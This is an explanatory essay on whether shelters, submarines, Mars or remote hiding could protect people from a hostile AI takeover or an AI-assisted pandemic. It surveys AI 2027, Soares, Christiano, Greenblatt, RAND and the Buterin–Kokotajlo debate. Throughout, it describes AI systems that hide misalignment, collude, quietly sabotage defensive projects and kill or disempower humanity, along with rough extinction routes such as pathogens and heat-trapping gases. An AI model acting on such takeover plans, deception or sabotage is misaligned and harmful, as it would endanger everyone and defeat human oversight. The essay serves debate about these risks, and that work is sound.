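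For someone in a bunker, the AI's most important ability is to keep running without people. An AI that killed most of humanity too early would also kill the people who keep its power stations running. If its machines then stopped, the occupants would have outlasted it, perhaps with only an ordinary stock of food. Under Premise 1, this could not happen because the system no longer needs anybody. Whether any AI could reach that point is disputed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the best-known scenario has one AI advance rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

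Some people also doubt premise 2, but it doesn't require the AI to hate us. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI could burn living things for energy to speed up its other projects, but by the essay's rough estimate, burning a square metre of the living world would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Industrial expansion is a more serious motive. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, industry on a large enough scale would kill people by default, although sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to an AI.

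### The bunkers and submarines of AI 2027

The best-known account of people in bunkers facing a superintelligence is part of one sentence in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In "race", one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China each hand their military and industry over to AI systems that secretly do not share human aims. The two systems then negotiate a treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it serves them, but it has inherited its predecessors' aims.

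Before Consensus-1 attacks, robots fill special economic zones around the world and large parts of the ocean, while people live on a generous basic income. In early 2030 the machines spread over the prairies and icecaps. About three months later, Consensus-1 decides the remaining people are too much of an obstacle and kills most of them within hours with a biological attack. Drones then kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

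In the story, people in a bunker survive an attack that kills nearly everyone else. They die later only because the AI has a second stage ready and factories to supply it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* states the same condition, saying that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Submarine crews would have a better hiding place than people in bunkers, because submarines can move and navies have spent decades making them hard to find. But a submarine has to return to port for food after a few months, and by then the superintelligence, Consensus-1, would control every port.

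The long wait before the attack is a bigger problem for shelter owners than the drones. Consensus-1 waits until it is nearly certain to succeed, and people trust it more with every quiet week. If the months before the disaster are the most peaceful and prosperous in history, nobody knows when to go into a bunker. The preppers in the story must either live underground or have been lucky to be inside at the right moment. Unlike a billionaire's second home, Jebari's refuge would avoid this problem because it always has people in it.

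The ending is weak evidence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even if they are unlikely. The fate of the bunkers is one such detail. It illustrates what would follow if an AI completely controlled industry and wanted people gone, but it gives no independent reason to expect an AI to have that control or that goal.

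### Staying hidden

A shelter starts leaving records before anyone pours concrete. The owner buys land, applies for a permit, hires an engineer and pays a builder, who orders steel from a supplier. Lorries deliver food and batteries. Nobody is hunting the owner when most of these records are made, so people make little effort to hide them, and the owner cannot take them back later. Mark Zuckerberg's non-disclosure agreements could stop painters from talking about his project, but the planning office still had a file on it.

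Most shelters leave digital records that a hostile superintelligence could find. A modern bunker with filtered air and its own power supply needs dozens of suppliers, nearly all of whom keep their accounts on computers. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, goes too far in claiming that if a single record of a hideout exists anywhere, an AGI will have it. An AGI could not read a paper map in a locked drawer if nobody had photographed it.

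An occupied shelter also produces detectable physical signs. The surrounding rock can absorb heat from people and machinery only for a time, and air intakes must reach the surface. Radio transmissions reveal that somebody is there, but a group that never transmits cannot ask anyone for help.

The equipment that lets people stay underground for longer also makes them easier to notice, so an engineer usually has to trade endurance against concealment. Tinned food in a cellar needs almost no power but eventually runs out. An underground farm like the one Jebari's refuge would need could feed people for decades, but the heat from its lamps would be hard to hide.

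A system with decisive power could also search for shelters without any records. In AI 2027, the new factories produce a million robots a month before the takeover. If each robot from one month's output checked one square kilometre a day, together they would cover the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land in about five months. This estimate is crude, since a machine could pass over a sealed mine without noticing it, but it suggests that the search would be a small job for an opponent with that much industry.

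Premise 3 is therefore close to certain for the shelters described in newspapers, but less certain for a natural cave that two people stocked by hand and told no one about. Such a cave would lack most of what makes a modern shelter comfortable, or even habitable for long.

### Breaking in and waiting

Depth gives no lasting protection from an opponent with mining equipment. Gold miners in South Africa work nearly four kilometres down, far deeper than any private bunker, and a system that controls the world's industry can use the same kind of machines to dig into a shelter. A thick door and solid rock would delay it, which would help if an army were coming to the rescue, but under premise 1 there is no such army.

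The system may not even need to dig, because it could wait for the occupants to run out of supplies. Many besieging armies have gone home because they ran out of food or fell ill. The occupants of a shelter can hope to outlast their opponent only if waiting weakens it more than it weakens them, but a growing machine economy would get stronger as their supplies ran down.

AI 2027 gives some reference points for how fast a fully robotic economy might grow. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. A modern car factory takes less than a year to produce its own weight in cars, so a fully robotic economy might double in a year or less. Some plants and insects double in weeks. The most extreme suggestion is an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. AI 2027 describes all of this as hard to predict.

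Even the slowest of the machine figures is bad enough for the people underground. If an economy doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

The human economy grows by a factor of about 1.4 over ten years, while one that doubles every year grows by a factor of 1,024. If a hostile superintelligence's economy grew that fast, a family that used up a decade's supplies in a shelter would come out to face an opponent about a thousand times richer than when the family went in.

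Delay still has value, since ten more years of life matter even underground. It could be worth much more if somebody defeated the AI in the meantime, or if the AI broke down. But those possibilities are reasons to doubt that the AI's power was ever decisive, so anyone who stocks a bunker hoping for either one is counting on premise 1 being false.

### A planet that suits machines

Critch and Krueger argue that people might die even if an AI never attacks them, because it could change the conditions they need to survive. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature and air pressure, low radiation, and air and water without too many poisons. Machines can already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system, which by definition changes the whole Earth in a way that nobody can stop, would not need to keep any of these conditions survivable for its own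 sake.

They concede that any single route to disaster is unlikely, but argue that there are many routes and people have to escape all of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the seven conditions listed above has a 90% chance of staying within human limits for the next thirty years, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. Over three such periods, it falls to about 11%.

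Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where a person would almost certainly die. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, argues similarly in *The problem* (2025) that humans could not survive in most of the worlds a superintelligence might try to produce.

The comparison depends on the word "arbitrary". Engineers train AI systems on human writing to be useful to people, rather than picking them at random from all possible systems. We also can't learn much about which worlds are probable by counting the possible ones. Most possible arrangements of bricks are heaps, yet builders mostly produce houses. Critch and Krueger allow for this by limiting their claim to systems that nobody has tried to make safe, and they note that it is "not logically impossible" for people to survive a prepotent one.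 The argument is a strong reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would leave the planet habitable by luck, but a weaker basis for predicting what a real system would do.

Waste heat is the easiest of these dangers to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a large enough industry would warm the planet directly, without any greenhouse gases. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which comes to 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. If *w* is the waste heat per square metre and the greenhouse effect stays as it is, the average surface temperature *T* settles at about

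*T* = 288 × (1 + *w*/240)<sup>1/4</sup>,

measured in kelvins, where 288 K is today's average of 15 °C. The table starts from an AI-run economy that uses as much energy as humanity does now.

| Doublings | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat per square metre | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 watts | 15 °C |
| 8 | 256 times | 10 watts | 18 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 40 watts | 26 °C |
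| 12 | 4,096 times | 160 watts | 54 °C |

With a doubling time of one year, the first eight years would bring about three degrees of warming. Four years later, the planet's average temperature would be heading for a level close to the highest ever recorded outdoors. The oceans would delay the warming by some years. People living underground on a decade of supplies might not notice the warming until they opened the door, and a shelter in hot surroundings would struggle to shed its own heat.

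This only happens if the growth continues, stays on Earth and runs on nuclear power or on energy collected in space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An AI might also move its industry off the planet early, or want the Earth cool because computers run more efficiently in the cold. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* mentions both scorching waste heat and cooling close to absolute zero as possible outcomes, neither of which people could survive.

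A sealed shelter can keep people alive in lethal surroundings by maintaining the right temperature and air in a few rooms, as submarines and space stations do. But all three are designed for occupants who will eventually go home. If the outside never becomes habitable again, the shelter has to work forever, and no closed habitat has come close to that.

### Mars

Even moving to another planet might not protect people from a hostile AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, has described Mars as an insurance policy. Over lunch, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that AI could follow people there.

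*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes a conversation between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis at the SpaceX headquarters, which Business Insider dates to 2012. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless. He soon invested in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, to be closer to the technology.

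Hassabis was right that Mars would not be a safe refuge from a hostile AI. It would be a good refuge from a pandemic, because an infected traveller would spend months on the way and fall ill before landing. But software can be sent by radio, which takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and a colony would rely on computers for its air, water and heat. The colonists could avoid the danger by refusing all messages from Earth, but they would then lose software repairs and expert advice.

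A young colony would also depend on Earth for machinery, medicines and spare parts, so an AI that controlled the launch sites could defeat it by stopping the supply rockets. Nobody could hide the colony either, because its launches would have been public knowledge.

Mars is an even worse place than Earth for people to compete with machines. People there need pressurised rooms and manufactured oxygen, while robots have worked on the surface for years with neither. In the AI 2027 scenario, Consensus-1's machines have spread throughout the solar system by 2035 and launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material into space. A colony would therefore gain some delay, as a deep bunker would, but it would cost far more. Musk's investment in DeepMind was a more sensible response to Hassabis's objection than a faster rocket, because it was at least an attempt to influence the kind of AI people built.

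### Hiding without technology

The most difficult case for the argument is a group of about a hundred people who walk into a remote forest and live by hunting and gathering, because most of the points against a bunker don't apply to them. They have no phones, radios or generators, and they told nobody where they were going. They buy nothing, so no supplier has their address, and they have hardly any stores to run down. Their body heat is much like that of other large animals.

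According to AISafety.info's essay, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an exercise in estimating threats to humanity, noted that large populations already live in harsh, remote places. An AI might not deliberately attack these people because they would be no threat, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation.

The writer A. Nobody expects an AGI to hunt down the last survivor, because even a one-in-a-hundred-million risk is still a risk. But searching uses resources, and a system that weighs this against the benefit would stop once its machines had something more valuable to do than search again. How soon that happens depends on how much of the system's resources each search takes. In an economy of the size AI 2027 describes, it would be a very small share, so survivors cannot count on being too unimportant to look for.

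A commenter at The Argument, an online magazine, offers a more encouraging comparison. People are much cleverer than *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, and want to be rid of it, but they are nowhere near wiping it out. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence alone guarantees victory, but it is less reassuring for a hundred people in a forest. Mosquitoes exist in enormous numbers and breed within weeks, so their populations can recover from almost any setback. People have also held back from measures that would harm themselves or other species in the same places. A small group of people is more like the large, slow-breeding animals that people have wiped out, often without meaning to.

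Most of those animals lost their habitat or were hunted for food, and the forest group could lose its habitat too. Foragers usually live at well below one person per square kilometre, so a hundred of them need a few hundred square kilometres of healthy forest, with clean water and enough game. A factory complex could take that land without anyone noticing that people lived there. Warming would kill the plants and animals they depend on before it killed the foragers themselves. People in a sealed bunker could survive conditions that would kill the foragers within a season, but their supplies would eventually run out, even in a mild climate where foragers could live for generations. No known hiding place offers both protection from a deadly climate and a food supply that renews itself.

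The group probably gains the time until industry reaches its part of the world. That could be a few months or many decades, depending on how fast the AI expands and whether it cares about people at all. If other people stopped the AI partway, or if the AI slightly preferred to leave some humans alone, a silent group might do better than anyone in a bunker.

A group hiding in the forest might survive by staying uninteresting to the AI, but it would give up the purpose of a refuge. The group and its descendants would have to avoid metalworking, large settlements and radio for as long as the AI lasted. Without a receiver, they also couldn't tell whether the world had defeated its AI or the machines just hadn't reached them yet.

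## Would an AI takeover leave survivors, and could people defend themselves?

The case against shelters assumes that the AI would kill people, on purpose or by using up what they need to live, and that nobody strong enough would oppose it. People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about both assumptions, and some think a takeover would probably leave survivors.

Leading figures in AI often quote their personal probability of "doom", but the word obscures this disagreement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean human extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Although a government deciding how hard to work on prevention might treat extinction and collapse as about equally bad, the difference is crucial for someone thinking of buying a bunker. A bunker is useless if everyone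 dies but could be valuable if a third of humanity does.

### Why an AI might kill everyone

Nate Soares of MIRI set out the main reasons an AI might kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He imagines an AI, completely indifferent to people, that would take the Sun's energy and also burn living things for fuel. It would have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever.

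Soares doesn't expect people to survive by being useful. Farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same material into something better. Horses lost most of their work to the car, and their numbers fell steeply. Those that remain survive because people like horses, and he argues that nobody knows how to build an AI that likes people in that way. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about humanity is almost as hard as making it completely safe.

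Industry could also kill people without anyone intending it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs used the world's resources for their own ends and didn't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this might happen. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and some gain legal rights and political office. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but by then they have little money and few votes, and most of those still alive starve within a few years after farming ends. A bunker full of rice would delay starvation for its owner. But the process is slow and visible, so people would have years to stop it while they still had some power.

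### The price of keeping people alive

Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but that the probability was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He argues mainly that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The main loss from sparing people would be time, because industry would have to grow a little more slowly to keep the Earth livable. He puts the delay at closer to a month than a year. For a system that planned to use other galaxies over the next ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion.

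Christiano thinks humanity would gladly spend far more than a trillionth of the world's yearly income, or about $100, on treating fictional characters well, even though people hardly care about that. An AI with an equally faint interest in human survival could act on it using a similarly tiny share of its resources. It might have picked up that interest in training, or it might expect to deal one day with other powerful beings who wanted humans kept alive.

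However, a slight preference for sparing people would be enough to save them only if the AI had little use for one more galaxy after its first billion. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, the AI would lose a tiny share of the total, but still around a hundred billion stars. If it valued every galaxy equally, and humanity at less than one of them, it would choose the galaxy.

Soares conceded more in this exchange than his essay's title suggests. He allowed that humanity might have a small future, on an asteroid turned into a computer or in a zoo run by aliens. But he expects that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans would replace them with a version it preferred, much as nature lovers might redesign the wilderness to end animal suffering. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since restated their position in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part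 of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call survival a niche scenario and extinction overwhelmingly more likely, but explain that the book's title is a warning and does not express complete certainty.

Ryan Greenblatt has put numbers on the question for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs (systems that act against their developers' intentions) take over, he guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He reaches the average by assuming that about 35% of people would die in the cases without extinction:

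0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This estimate rests on Greenblatt's guess that an AI would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. In perhaps a fifth of cases, that motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, for example, or several AIs might be competing too fiercely to slow down. One reader replied that he could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. Because two people who accept the same basic argument differ so widely, Greenblatt's 25% is better read as a sign that extinction is far from certain than as a measurement. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

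### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer's 2025 study at RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change, and did not count any that ended in collapse short of extinction.

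Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. This is the study's best support for remote shelters, though it applies equally to islands and to villages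 with a blocked road.

Some industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though carbon dioxide could not. They trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave no habitable refuge on the surface. A bunker would give little protection, because its occupants could never come out.

Vermeer fairly describes the attack as "very hard," but the original hypothesis still failed for two of the three methods.

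The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could take control after killing similarly few people, then kill everyone else over any length of time. It could also use methods other than the three that RAND chose.

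The objection is sound, but it only addresses whether anyone would survive a sudden attack. RAND's work suggests that someone probably would. Whether the survivors stayed alive would depend on who controlled the world afterwards, which cannot be determined from RAND's calculations about warheads and germs.

### Would the killing stop halfway?

Some people expect an AI takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, with little in between. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that this is because humans would fight back. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity would face billions of people with every reason to destroy it, so it would do better to take over almost bloodlessly or to kill nearly everyone.

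One forecast along these lines gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills under 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. If only the two deadlier outcomes count as takeovers, and the middle one kills half of humanity on average, a takeover would kill

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%

of people on average. But that average describes hardly any of the cases, because in most of them nearly everyone dies.

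The bombing of Rotterdam is also a problem for this view. The Dutch army surrendered afterwards because its commanders thought further resistance would only get more people killed. A superintelligence with overwhelming force might kill a few million people, obtain a surrender and see no need to kill the rest. The argument works best for an AI strong enough to threaten everyone but weak enough to fear retaliation.

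The forecast's categories also make the outcomes look more extreme than they are. One per cent of the world's population is about 81 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. A catastrophe on that scale would count as "few deaths", but many of those people might have survived somewhere safer.

AI could also cause disasters without a takeover. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Nearly everyone on Earth would survive a disaster that killed millions.

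Participants in forecasting tournaments also considered partial catastrophes more likely than extinction. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports older forecasts in which the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 2% and 0.4%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that some people would survive at least three-quarters of such catastrophes. This estimate is rough, because medians can't strictly be divided this way and the forecasters were not thinking only of superintelligence.

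Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that the claim of extinction needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could cause terrible damage does not show that rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They also describe permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all lasting influence over the future but may go on living, even comfortably. The split between extinction and few deaths leaves out this outcome because it is based only on how many people die.

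### Where a shelter would change the outcome

These forecasts set an upper limit on the chance that a shelter would save its owner in a takeover. It can do so only if the takeover leaves survivors and the owner would otherwise have died, so the limit is the probability that both are true. That is about 26% (0.75 × 0.35) with Greenblatt's numbers and about 11% (0.04 / 0.37) with the split forecast.

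The real benefit would be smaller, because a shelter would only delay many of those deaths. Greenblatt breaks the danger down by cause, and his rough figures for extinction add up to about 25%.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | What a shelter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Keep people alive until their supplies ran out |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Protect people until the fighting ended |
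| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | Very little, if the AI searched for them |

A shelter is most likely to help during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would otherwise find it harder to ensure victory. Christiano likewise thinks weak systems might carry out threats to make people back down. Some takeover attempts would also fail. If an AI released a pandemic and then lost, the survivors would come out into a damaged world still run by humans, which is the situation shelters are meant for. Greenblatt notes that measures that cannot prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce such deaths.

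People would usually not need a bunker if the AI decided to spare them. Greenblatt's notes include an exception, in which an AI with only a very slight concern for humanity might boil the oceans and wreck the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. The AI would build that shelter to survive what it was about to do, an advantage a private bunker would lack.

People might also survive under the AI's rule with no hope of rebuilding. A commenter called Viliam, discussing AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI could ignore a few survivors underground, because they would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to do anything important, and the AI would then bomb them. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, argues that even assigning several superintelligent police to every living human would take few of an AI's resources. He meant this as a reason for an AI to let people live, since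 it could easily stop them from building a rival. But the same police would stop a refuge from restoring civilisation, though the refuge would still have served a family that wanted only to stay alive.

The forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* gives advice for four cases, depending on whom the AI is hostile to. If it is hostile to nobody and is only gathering atoms, the post recommends distance, such as a colony on Mars or, in the short term, a good boat. If it targets selected people who threaten it, the post recommends being harmless and not building a rival AI. If a dictatorship uses it against one nation, the post advises that nation's citizens to move to a neutral country. If it is hostile to everyone, the post recommends submitting and adapting. Although the post compares its approach to building nuclear bunkers, it does not recommend a bunker in any of these cases. Most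 of its advice is doubtful. One reader pointed out that people kill many harmless ants, and that survivors would need to be worth more to the AI than the resources they used. Moving to a neutral country is the most practical suggestion, because it would also help in an ordinary war.

### Buterin's case for defence

In his July 2025 reply to AI 2027, Vitalik Buterin rejects the assumption that the AI would face no serious opposition. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and he asks why people with technology that good would have no better protection against germs a year later. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

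He starts with the biological attack. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this cut would leave at most one new infection per case, and the outbreak would not grow.

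Buterin estimates that these defences together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, but a tenfold cut would still let measles spread. The warnings also work only if a test recognises the infection, which the designer of a weapon meant to spread unnoticed would try to prevent. Without the warnings, the reduction is sixfold. To address this, Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for genetic sequences that nobody has seen before. He admits that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules), but he doubts that either could produce a sudden, clean victory.

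A defence would not have to save everyone. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. Buterin sets three conditions for such defences to protect more than a few hobbyists:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
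3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier. On hacking, he expects defenders to win in the end. If only an attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find many bugs. But if everyone has one, developers can find and fix the bugs before releasing their software. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI research tool. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts. On persuasion, he wants each person to have a loyal AI on their own device to check what more powerful systems tell them. If time is short, it would be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have one.

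This defence would protect people where they live and work, so they wouldn't have to know when to enter a bunker, which is one of the worst problems with bunkers. It would also improve the chances of anyone who did have a bunker, since there would be people left outside to rescue them.

### Kokotajlo's answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength, working with a technology company, could block any particular attack, but objects that the scenario contains no such AI. The developers in the scenario never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can build the honest adviser on each person's phone. The new medicines and machines exist, but almost all come from two groups of AIs that secretly share an interest in taking over.

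Abram Demski, another commenter, concluded that if a particular defence would stop the takeover, the AIs asked to develop it could fail to do so or deliver a poor version. The researcher Tom Davidson thought staff might catch them by asking human experts for their fifty best ideas and comparing these with the AI's list. A missing good idea would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts this would work, because experts rarely agree on which ideas are best. An AI could therefore fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would be effective, and people who noticed would struggle to convince anyone else.

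Timing is another dispute. Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would cost a company more than three months. How much a lead matters depends on the speed of growth. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader stronger by a factor of

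2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead gives a 1.4-fold advantage, which a defender could plausibly overcome. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a 64-fold advantage.

In both cases the ratio stays the same as long as growth is steady. But Buterin himself said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, that a small lead widens if growth keeps accelerating. In the worst case, someone makes a sudden breakthrough and uses it to make all the other breakthroughs first. His hopes for defence therefore depend on growth without such a leap. Davidson adds, in Buterin's favour, that factories and equipment may take years to spread, which would make a six-month lead in research less decisive.

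Having several companies would not help if all their AIs were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thinks the AIs would probably join forces and share the gains. Davidson replied that one AI might betray the rest if people offered it a reward, and that people have laws and courts to make their promises credible. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. He also thinks that at some point people could no longer tell which AI was telling the truth.

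The two sides also define success differently. Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's three conditions could prevent a single decisive strike, but not that they would be enough to win the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still have to fight the robot armies of the United States and China. He concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, more like a war than a clean strike with germs, but he still expects humanity to lose. Bunkers would help more in a messy war than in the published ending, because the war would last longer, kill less uniformly and give people some warning.

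### What each side has to assume

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, showing who would build the defensive tools and when. He predicted Buterin would find that nobody could build them until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Buterin can answer that this timetable is an assumption. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more room for defence.

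| Question | Defence succeeds if | Takeover succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the strongest AIs serve? | At least one reliably works for people | All are misaligned, or the loyal ones are far behind |
| How large is the lead? | It is small, and no breakthrough widens it | It is months long while growth is very fast |
| Who controls police, armies and factories? | Many separate authorities | Governments have handed them to the leading AI |
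| Are the defences ready? | People install them before an attack | Time runs out, or the AI quietly obstructs the work |
| Is it enough to spoil the first attack? | Yes, because the risk of failure deters the AI | No, because the AI can win a longer war |

Buterin's argument could hold even if he is wrong on some points, but it requires people to have a strong AI that they can trust. Without one, they would have to get their filters, vaccines and security software from the system they were defending themselves against. Yudkowsky doubts that good defences would arrive in time even if people could build them. He wrote in the same discussion that chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

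Kokotajlo's side of the argument depends on more things going wrong at once. The leading AI has to be misaligned and hide it, stay ahead of every rival AI that is loyal to humans, and gain the trust of governments before anyone finds out. If any of these conditions fails, a war or pandemic could still kill millions, but people would still be fighting back, and a shelter might keep someone alive until it ended.

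## AI-assisted pandemics: filtered air, stockpiles and islands

Of all the disasters that AI might cause or worsen, a pandemic is the one in which a shelter has the clearest way of saving lives. Unlike a hostile superintelligence, a germ does not search for people who have shut themselves away. It is also too small to survive heat or strong ultraviolet light, and a fine filter will catch it. (An AI that released a germ and then sent machines after the survivors would be another matter.)

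Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, described the defender's advantage to 80,000 Hours in 2025 with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender can each release any substance into a box with one person inside, the attacker will probably win. But if ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only one of them, the defender may lose that person but can save the others by building walls between the boxes. Real populations are more like the ten boxes. Evolution also does not necessarily make germs deadlier. When Soviet weapons scientists grew anthrax in huge vats, it became better at growing there and worse at killing people.

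Researchers disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, whereas models from 2026 were more accurate. AI already helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on such tasks than those without it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological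 Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already raise the risk and that flawed safety tests may hide this. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reports five cases. Such research is weaker evidence of danger than an actual weapon would be, but the 2025 trial is no longer very reassuring, because the models it tested are out of date.

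### A tent, a fan and some filters

The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn has developed a simple bioshelter in which a fan pushes outside air through several fine filters into an inflatable plastic tent. The air pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole instead of in. Because a strong gust of wind could reverse the flow, the tent stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse. The tent has a large room, a small room and an airlock.

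Anything that crosses the shelter wall needs its own precautions. Waste leaves through a one-way system, like those in high-security laboratories. Water comes from an old underground source and is heated to kill germs. Entry is the weakest point, and Horn would model it on laboratories that breed germ-free animals and move them between cages through tunnels sterilised with hydrogen peroxide vapour. The vapour would kill germs on a protective suit or a box of supplies, but it could not treat an infection inside someone's body.

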